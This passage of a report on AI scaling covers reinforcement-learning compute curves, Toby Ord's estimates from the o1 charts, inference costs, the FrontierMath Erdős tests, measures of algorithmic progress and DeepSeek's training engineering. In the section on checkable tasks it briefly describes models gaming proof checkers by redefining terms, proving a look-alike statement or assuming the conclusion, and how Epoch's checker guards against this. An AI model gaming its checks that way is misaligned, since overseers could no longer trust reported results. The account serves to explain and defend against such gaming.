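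pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning and C is the compute spent on it. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the rest of the run followed it closely. The fitted value of B was 1.70. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, which implies that the model would never get much more than 64.5 per cent of attempts right, however long the run continued.

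With B at 1.70, reinforcement learning on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems makes most of its gain within a short range of compute and then nearly stops improving. A model that has used a tenth of C_mid has made 2 per cent of its total gain, rising to 50 per cent at C_mid and 98 per cent at ten times C_mid. The low end is rough because the team left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. Another tenfold increase would add less than 2 per cent of the total gain. In the Chinchilla formula for pre-training, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30 per cent of the removable error, so further increases continue to bring gains.

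A developer can raise the ceiling by changing something other than compute. Storing some numbers at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing 32,000 tokens of working instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Longer runs repeated the same problems, so fresh problems might also have raised the ceiling, but the team didn't test that separately.

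The prediction depended heavily on the choice of formula. When the team fitted the kind of curve researchers use for pre-training to the same 50,000 hours, the curve predicted that the model would eventually get every problem right.

### Dividing compute between the two stages

Khatri and colleagues left open how pre-training affects the returns to reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), because experiments with large language models would have cost too much. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then gave them reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution, and 0 otherwise.

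Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same amount to the share of puzzles a model solved. This fits the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found, which is nearly straight in the middle. Models that predicted human moves better after pre-training also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and models that had trained on more games improved faster.

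As the total budget grew, the best share to give reinforcement learning also grew, from 5 to 32 per cent for a 20-million-parameter model. A smaller test, with a 1-billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems, showed the same dependence on pre-training. So reinforcement learning seems to complement pre-training more than replace it, at least in models this small. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar straight-line rise in a rating of playing strength, and predictions that held for runs with up to a hundred times more compute.

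Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. It might only make the model more likely to use methods it already has, in which case pre-training would limit what the model can do. Shen and colleagues found evidence for both views. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that the model had given a probability below 5 per cent, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The larger models got better at solving a puzzle in one attempt, but barely better at solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

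Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on mathematics. They sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may not be new, since 16 attempts can easily miss one that the original model rarely used.

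### Ord's estimate from the o1 charts

In October 2025, Toby Ord extended his criticism of scaling to reinforcement learning. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI had published with o1. They plot accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and for reasoning in the other, both on logarithmic axes. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord judged that each covers roughly a hundredfold increase.

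On his reading, 100 times more reasoning raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. Because accuracy rose about half as fast with reinforcement learning, he concluded that going from 20 to 80 per cent that way would take 10,000 times the compute. As a rule of thumb, ten times more reinforcement learning improves accuracy about as much as three times more reasoning.

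The arithmetic roughly holds. If accuracy rises in a straight line, the reinforcement-learning chart shows a gain of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 such increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. But accuracy can't rise in a straight line all the way to 100 per cent. If the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) instead grow by the same factor with each tenfold increase, the same chart gives about 11,000 times. Ord also used a later chart for OpenAI's o3 model, in which 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 26 to 88 per cent. That chart gives 7,400 by the straight-line method and 4,500 by the odds method. Ten thousand is at the high end of these four figures, but all of them are far above a hundred.

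Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning helped o1 mainly by teaching it to use longer reasoning well. He estimates that the training brought a modest gain at a fixed reasoning length, and a much larger one by making it worthwhile to reason about 30 times longer. If so, much of the compute needed for these gains is used when people run the model.

Ord then compared this with the jumps between GPT generations, each of which he took, in round figures, to use a hundred times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates suggested that matching such a jump takes about a thousand times more reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, so it would take a million times more compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4.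 From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5 (from 2 units to 11), and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 500,000. Ord gives the second figure as a million because he compares the total with pre-training alone. Neither increase is affordable.

The estimate of a million is much less well supported than the estimate of 10,000, because it combines a slope from a few unlabelled points with a conversion rate from other systems. It also assumes that a trend measured on one competition would hold for general ability. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepted that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but objected that the data are thin and that better training methods change the slope. It pointed out that Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had more than twice the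 slope of DeepSeek's method on comparable tests, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If a better method doubled the slope in OpenAI's chart, the 10,000 would fall to 100, the same as for longer reasoning.

However, a run with a steeper slope still has a ceiling, and it reaches that ceiling sooner. Ord expects his straight lines to be the middle of S-shaped curves. The published experiments can't show where the largest companies are on their curves.

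### Whether reasoning stays expensive

Ord's larger worry is that gains from longer reasoning have to be paid for at every use. Epoch replied that the price of any given level of ability falls fast. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. That is about a fivefold fall per year, the low end of Epoch's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Cheaper chips, smaller models that imitate larger ones and more concise reasoning all contribute. Epoch warned that these smaller models are more brittle and do best on benchmarks, so costs in real-world use may fall more slowly.

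These falling prices mostly help people who can wait. Anyone who wants the newest ability pays a high price now and will pay one again for the next. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score had dropped very quickly, but that much of the progress at the top had required costlier models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch expects a chip shortage to raise the price of the best models while cheaper ones catch up.

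Spending has also risen partly because models now finish larger tasks, which take more compute, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. A model that uses ten times the tokens for ten times the work hasn't become less efficient. Redwood concludes that most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable spending.

One of Ord's readers raised OpenAI's argument that better models are worth more, so their revenue pays for the compute. That argument fails if a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much but needs more than twice the compute. The reader thought this assumption about value was too simple and asked for evidence on how value grows with ability, which Ord's figures don't supply. Other readers disputed his premise that pre-training had stalled. Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable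 slowdown from 2027, so the main part of his forecast is still untested.

### Paying for more attempts: the Erdős problems

Companies announce the problems their models solve, but seldom the number of attempts or the cost. Epoch AI tested several models under fixed conditions in September 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered interesting and hard. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

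Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more.

| | Fixed budget | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Cost | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
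| Cost per conjecture solved | about $10,000 | about $44,000 |

By these figures, the three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each, but that is an overestimate because some of the money went on solving the first two conjectures again. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software also charged Astra at another model's prices, about half its own, so the failed attempts had really cost $545 to $572 each. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at Astra's true prices. This excluded a $405 solution from the original run, which is one of the three "extra" solutions. The $20,000 is therefore what the run would have cost under its own rules, and it actually cost more.

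Astra's success rate over repeated attempts varied sharply between conjectures. It solved two of them in all ten attempts, and three others in 4 attempts out of 10. On 56 more, it made 172 attempts and solved none, which suggests an average chance of success per attempt below about 2 per cent. More attempts helped with the three conjectures it solved only some of the time, but would have been an inefficient way to make progress on the 56 it never solved.

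Others have solved some of the rest. According to the running list on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The list doesn't give the number of failed attempts behind the outside solutions, so it doesn't show how much came from a better model and how much from more compute.

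### The limit of checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both depend on a check that can cheaply tell good attempts from bad ones thousands of times over, as software can in mathematics and programming. The check also has to be hard to fool, because a model in training will learn whatever behavior is rewarded. Epoch's Lean checker, for example, guards against submissions that redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, prove a similar-looking statement instead, or assume the conclusion.

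Even in mathematics, the answers to most questions are hard to check. Adamczewski and Bloom note that earlier benchmarks of open problems included only those whose solution is an object a computer can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. Most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. Lean can check a proof of any statement that someone can express in it, so a computer can check solutions to many of these problems too.

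Writing a proof in Lean can take an enormous amount of extra work. OpenAI's model produced an 18-page proof about one Erdős problem, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a result that the paper could cite. The alternative is to have people judge the proofs. In another project, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, and the organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system. Lean is therefore a workaround for the shortage of checkable tasks in mathematics, but it is laborious and can't be used in fields whose questions nobody can state formally.

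The shortage would matter much less if skills that a model learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it improved at programming but not on every kind of task. Khatri and colleagues also trained on mathematics and code together, and measured steady gains in each.

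In models of this size, then, a developer who wants reliable gains in a field has to supply tasks and a checker for that field. Ord makes the same point about the largest models, and adds that benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to everything that nobody benchmarks. Epoch thinks that much of the work since o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to new fields. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters for only 200 rounds of adjustment, so transfer between fields may be better in larger models trained for longer. Nobody has published a controlled test of that at the scale of the leading companies.

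## Retrospective studies: how much progress came from better methods

A scaling experiment keeps the method fixed and varies the compute. To measure how much progress came from better methods, researchers instead fix a level of performance and compare how much compute older and newer methods need to reach it. This comparison gives the compute-equivalent gain of the newer methods.

Researchers measure such a gain in two main ways. One is to collect published models from many years, fit a formula that links their performance to their size, training text and date, and read off how much the date mattered. This captures everything that changed, including unpublished methods, but it can't identify which change caused the gain. It also has trouble separating the effect of a new method from that of a bigger budget when developers adopt both at once, as they usually do. The other way is to take a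 modern model, swap one component for its older counterpart, retrain it, and see how much more compute it needs to do as well as before. This test, called an ablation, identifies the cause of a gain, but only for the changes researchers thought to test, at sizes they had enough compute to train.

### Estimates from published models

Most later work starts from a regression estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 400 language models and could use 231, which they judged by their error on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text.

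The team took the Chinchilla formula, dropped the term for irreducible error, which they couldn't estimate reliably from the data, and added the publication date. The new formula assumes that each parameter and each token of training text counts for more in newer models, by factors that grow at constant rates. Compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective text each doubled every 17 months, the compute needed for a given error would halve every eight and a half months.

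In the team's preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The study's much-quoted figure of 22,000x for 2014 to 2023 is what the team called a naive extrapolation. Nine years at 8.4 months per halving would give only about 7,400x. The larger figure uses a halving time of 7.8 months, the median of the ten best-fitting versions of the formula, over slightly more than nine years. Over nine years, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to gains of about 190x and 17 million x.

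No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000x, so the total of 22,000x has not been checked directly. Ho and colleagues point out that the lack of such comparisons is unsurprising, since early researchers rarely spent huge amounts of compute on language models. They also found that physical compute, which grew about a millionfold over the same years, mattered more than methods. They estimate that the growth in scale accounts for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in text prediction. The transformer alone gave a gain of about 7x (interval 3x to 46x), equal to nearly two years of average progress in methods.

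That study covers only pre-training, and many of the abilities people now care about come from later training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score per model, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that a model's score equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

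Because k is in an exponent, a modest error in it changes the answer a lot. With the value from Llama 2 (0.20), the gain is about 4x a year. With the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12), it is about 20x, because if compute contributes less, more of the improvement must have come from methods. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1x to 50x, where 1x means no progress in methods.

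The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. They are estimates of how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing model. A trend line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with the least training compute shows the compute required falling by 16x to 60x a year.

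| What the estimate compares | Years covered | Fall in compute per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting text, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | about 3x | Compute and methods rose together |
| Combined benchmark score, leading models | models up to 2025 | about 6x (1x to 50x) | The return to compute comes from three model families |
| Benchmark score, the most efficient models that match an existing one | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | Benchmarks may flatter later models |

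The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining can raise benchmark scores a lot without improving text prediction, so estimates that include them should be higher. Tracking only the most efficient models also gives a faster rate of progress than tracking the leading ones. The 2025 benchmark study found about 9x a year for the models with the best methods.

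Some of it is probably error. On LessWrong, a discussion forum, a reader of the catch-up post objected that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training text over time. The reader also noted that later models have more often had reasoning training. The post's author reasonably replied that reasoning training is itself a better method, but conceded that it may make the comparison improper, because a count of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses while reasoning.

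Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but adds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change the estimates by close to a factor of ten. Epoch also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data. A regression can't distinguish between learning better from the same text and choosing better text, which matters here because data is one of the inputs that could run short.

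### Taking the improvements out

If methods really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to find the improvements responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who date this gain to 2012–2023, tried to identify them by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Their ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, roughly 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3.

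| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately, instead of one size for all | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Choice between three schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05x |

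To compare the versions, the team measured the compute each needed to reach an error of 5.3 nats, the lowest that all of them could reach. A model with that error is very weak. It typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5 per cent, compared with nearly 15 per cent for the 10^24 FLOP model in the earlier Chinchilla example.

The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the loss was 1.33x, compared with the 3.55x predicted by multiplying the separate results. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before it. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7x, but they measured 7.9x. Their explanation is that parts of a system suit one another, so an old part does more damage in a modern model than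 in the model it came from. Multiplying published ablation results therefore tends to overstate progress.

The team couldn't easily test some other improvements at this size, so it took estimates from the literature. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might give a 2x gain, better data 3x, and better ways of splitting text into tokens 1.6x. Multiplied by the measured 7.9x, these gains come to about 76x. The regression estimate is 290 times larger than that.

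### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the gap comes from improvements whose value depends on the size of the run. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to each family after subtracting an irreducible error of 1.9 nats. The remaining error scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformers and −0.067 for the LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. The fitted curves give a ratio of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

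By contrast, the transformer with the older components had almost the same slope as the modern one, so the newer components seem to help about equally at any size. Changing the optimiser made little difference to the slope either.

The other scale-dependent change is the shift from the 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and training text to the Chinchilla advice. The two give similar results for small runs but diverge for large ones, because the 2020 advice puts most of the extra compute into model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this shift without training any models. They assumed that developers had followed the 2020 advice and that the published Chinchilla formula was exactly right, although Besiroglu and colleagues had shown that its constants fit the data badly.

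The team extended all its curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352x gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7x, and everything else for 2.6x. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360x, or 11.7 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for 10.3 of those doublings, or 88 per cent. The regression estimate of 22,000x is still 6.5 times larger. The gap might reflect better data, other improvements the team didn't include, or errors in its curves or in the regression. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting for the link between a model's compute and its measured efficiency could cut the regression estimate by about a factor of ten.

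All of the large estimates are extrapolations from tiny models. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest transformer run took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves by a factor of about 65,000. The Delphi forecast, the best public test of this kind of prediction, covered a factor of 300. When they raised or lowered the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent, holding the error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Under a cruder version of the same test, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. They also warn that very few researchers have tuned LSTMs at large sizes, so part of the difference in slope may come from that lack of tuning. The two changes accounted for most of the total in every version, so the conclusion about where the gains came from is more reliable than any estimate of their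 size.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reaches a similar conclusion. It separates improvements that depend on compute from those that don't, and estimates the transformer's advantage at 10x to 50x at large scale.

### Whether better methods need more compute

This matters for the track-record argument because most of the reconstructed gain came from designs that became more valuable as runs grew. Without that growth, researchers would have seen much less of it. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in methods may have been worth only about 20x over a decade, less than the 32x they attribute to better hardware. If workarounds generally behave like this, they can't fully replace compute, because their benefits depend on developers continuing to add it.

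Measured efficiency can also grow when methods don't improve. If a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same methods and 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2x. A forecaster who extends the first trend is partly counting growth in compute as progress in methods.

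An idea that helps little in a small trial may also help a great deal in a large run, so researchers with few chips may discard it. However, the study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about the methods developers rely on now.

An appendix to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development, puts the issue in a toy model. The usual assumption is that capability C equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. The alternative is an extreme case in which methods help only as far as there is compute to use them:

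C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller. With some invented numbers, the two formulas behave like this:

| Methods (A) | Compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

Under the second formula, capability stays at T² as long as compute stays at 10, even if methods improve a hundredfold.

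Cunningham and colleagues accept the evidence that past methods favoured large runs, but suggest that researchers found such methods because growing compute made them worth looking for. Researchers have little reason to search for a design that needs far more compute than anyone has, and no way to test it. If compute stopped growing, they might instead look for ways to get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the inputs people have in abundance shape what they invent.

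The appendix has no data on this, and the history of large models can't contain any because compute kept growing throughout. A better test would be to have many people compete to improve training at a small, fixed scale and see how far they get.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is close to that test. It is an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, entrants must reach an error of 3.28 nats on a fixed set of web text, using at most about 124 million active parameters per token. The target matches AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2.

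Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. That is a 31-fold gain on the same hardware. By comparison, the four newer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested together gave a 1.33-fold gain. So people who set out to improve small runs found much larger gains than mainstream improvements offer at that size, as the directed-technical-change argument would predict.

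The comparison is loose, though, because the competition measures training time while the ablations measured FLOP. A program that keeps the chips busier shortens training without reducing the amount of calculation. Contributors also tuned everything to one target on one kind of machine. METR cautions that what matters when training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion.

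Progress was also uneven. Contributors reached 3 minutes by January 2025, a 15-fold gain in about eight months. Many of the early gains came from adding existing techniques, such as rotary encoding, to a plain starting program. The record then stayed near 3 minutes until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, before falling to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. From January 2025 to March 2026, contributors kept finding improvements, including many that nobody had published elsewhere, but the total gain was only about twofold.

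In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues credit better algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level of error, but they give no source. The speedrun, which holds hardware fixed, accounts for at most 31x of this, all since May 2024. Better methods would have had to provide roughly another 22x between 2019 and the speedrun's first record, a period for which the competition has no data.

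A similar figure that does have a source doesn't hold hardware fixed. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's original GPT-2 run took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours and cost about $43,000. Karpathy can now beat that model's score on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours, on eight H100s, for about $73. He calls this a 600-fold fall in cost. It breaks down as follows:

| | 2019 | 2026 | Change |
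|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 168 | 3.04 | 55x |
| Chip-hours | 5,376 | 24.3 | 221x |
| Price per chip-hour | $8 | $3 | 2.7x |
| Total cost | $43,000 | $73 | about 590x |

Cheaper chip-hours account for 2.7x of the fall. The other 221x combines better methods with much newer and faster chips, so methods alone must have contributed less than 221x. The 700x may come from some other comparison, but without evidence that the hardware stayed the same, it is safer to read it as the joint effect of better methods and better chips.

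### The record of other algorithms

Computer scientists have measured progress in methods for much longer in other fields than in machine learning, and Ho and colleagues review some of that work in their 2024 study. In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran a "time leap challenge" for SAT solvers, programs that try to make a long logical formula true by choosing which of its parts are true and which are false. They ran solvers from 2019 on 1999-era hardware, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems. For SAT solving, then, 20 years of better methods were worth roughly as much as 20 years of better machines, and the new methods worked well even on the old machines.

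Solvers for linear programming, the mathematics of allocating limited resources, have a similar history. One comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020 found that better methods had made them 9 times faster, and 50 times faster on a harder kind of problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Better hardware made them about 20 times faster over the same period. The newer solvers also solved problems that the older ones couldn't finish in any reasonable time.

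These are successful fields, and people tend to measure progress where there has been some. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson tried to avoid this bias in 2021 by surveying more than 100 important families of algorithms. Many families stagnated, while others improved a great deal. For problems with a million items, 30 to 43 per cent of the families improved faster than hardware did.

The improvements were also larger for larger problems, which is common in computing. Suppose an old method needs n² steps to process n items and a new one needs n × log₂(n). The new method is about 100 times faster with a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster with a million. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM fits this pattern. The survey's most useful result for the track-record argument is that many families stagnated, because Sutton's examples and most of the studies of language models come from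 fields where researchers did find something better.

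## Case reports: how developers get more from the chips they have

Retrospective studies estimate how much compute better methods saved, but they rarely show how engineers worked around a particular shortage. Developers' technical reports sometimes do. DeepSeek publishes some of the most detailed reports, and its engineers work under a publicly known constraint, since US export controls restrict the chips that Nvidia may sell in China.

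### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800 for the Chinese market by slowing the links between chips in its H100 design, to comply with the export rules of the time. DeepSeek gives this breakdown of the cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
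|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| All later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is what renting the chips for the official training run would have cost. The total excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which DeepSeek tested designs, algorithms and data. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of V3, so the table probably doesn't leave out a failed final run.

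Trial runs can use a lot of compute even in the later stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model, objects to single dollar figures like V3's and describes the developers' own tuning. To choose one setting for one stage of later training, the developers tested four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. These runs used about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what V3's table lists for all its later training.

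DeepSeek's report that V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to predict that a model like V3 would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. V3 took so few chip-hours because its design needed relatively little calculation, and the older scaling laws still describe it well.

### From V3 to V4

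DeepSeek previewed two successors, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table estimates pre-training compute by the rule of six FLOP per token for each active parameter, meaning one the model uses for that token.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
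| Training text (tokens) | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Longest text it can handle (tokens) | 128,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

By this estimate, V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's internal tests, straight after pre-training, it beat V3.2, a model that came between V3 and V4, on most benchmarks. So better methods and more text more than made up for the reduction in compute. DeepSeek still wanted more compute, though, and also used its better methods to train V4-Pro, which took about three times as much compute as V3.

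### Running part of the model

Mixture of experts accounts for much of V3's low training cost. Each layer of a transformer does two jobs. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In all but the first three layers of V3, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward block with 257 smaller blocks called experts. The layer then handles each token in three steps:

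1. It scores 256 of the experts by comparing the token's list of numbers with a list that represents each expert.
2. It sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores, and also to one shared expert that processes every token.
3. It adds the outputs together, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

For each token, 9 of the 257 experts run, and the model as a whole uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. If all the experts ran, training would take 18 times as much calculation. That figure overstates the saving, because an ordinary model as good as V3 wouldn't need 671 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues used an estimate from the literature of about a 2x gain.

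A comparison with another model gives a similar figure. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes Apertus-70B, an ordinary transformer trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly the same number as V3. Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours, a little over twice as many as V3's pre-training. By the six-FLOP rule, Apertus needed 1.9 times as much calculation, so most of the gap comes from V3's smaller number of active parameters. This comparison ignores any difference in quality between the two models.

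If a few experts receive most of the tokens, the chips running them fall behind while others sit idle. To balance the load, DeepSeek adds a small correction to each expert's score when choosing which experts process a token. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

The other problem is moving data between chips. V3's experts for each layer were spread across 64 chips in eight machines, and without changes, sending the tokens' data between them would have taken about as long as the calculation. Links between machines carried 50 gigabytes a second, against 160 inside a machine, so DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four machines. It also had the chips calculate on one batch while data for another was in transit. Managing this communication took 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent.

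V4 no longer has the four-machine limit. Instead, DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, so that one group calculates while the next group's data arrives. The model ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without this grouping in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses matter most.

DeepSeek also calculated how fast links need to be. In V4-Pro, an expert does 6,144 FLOP for every byte of data that has to travel, so communication can overlap fully with calculation as long as the chip does no more than 6,144 FLOP in the time its link carries one byte. Above that ratio, the bandwidth shortage that Kokotajlo's reviewers raised starts to matter. A chip maker who speeds up calculation but not the links will eventually exceed that ratio.

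### Shorter numbers and a newer optimiser

A chip can do more calculations per second if each number takes up less space. Developers commonly train with 16 binary digits (bits) per number. DeepSeek did most of V3's calculation with 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed and reduces memory use.

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the software rescales the numbers to fit the available range before calculating. One unusually large number can make all the others less accurate. DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It kept the most sensitive parts of the calculation, including attention, at higher precision.

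The H800 also kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up 8-bit products, which led to errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. To limit these errors, DeepSeek moved the running totals to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

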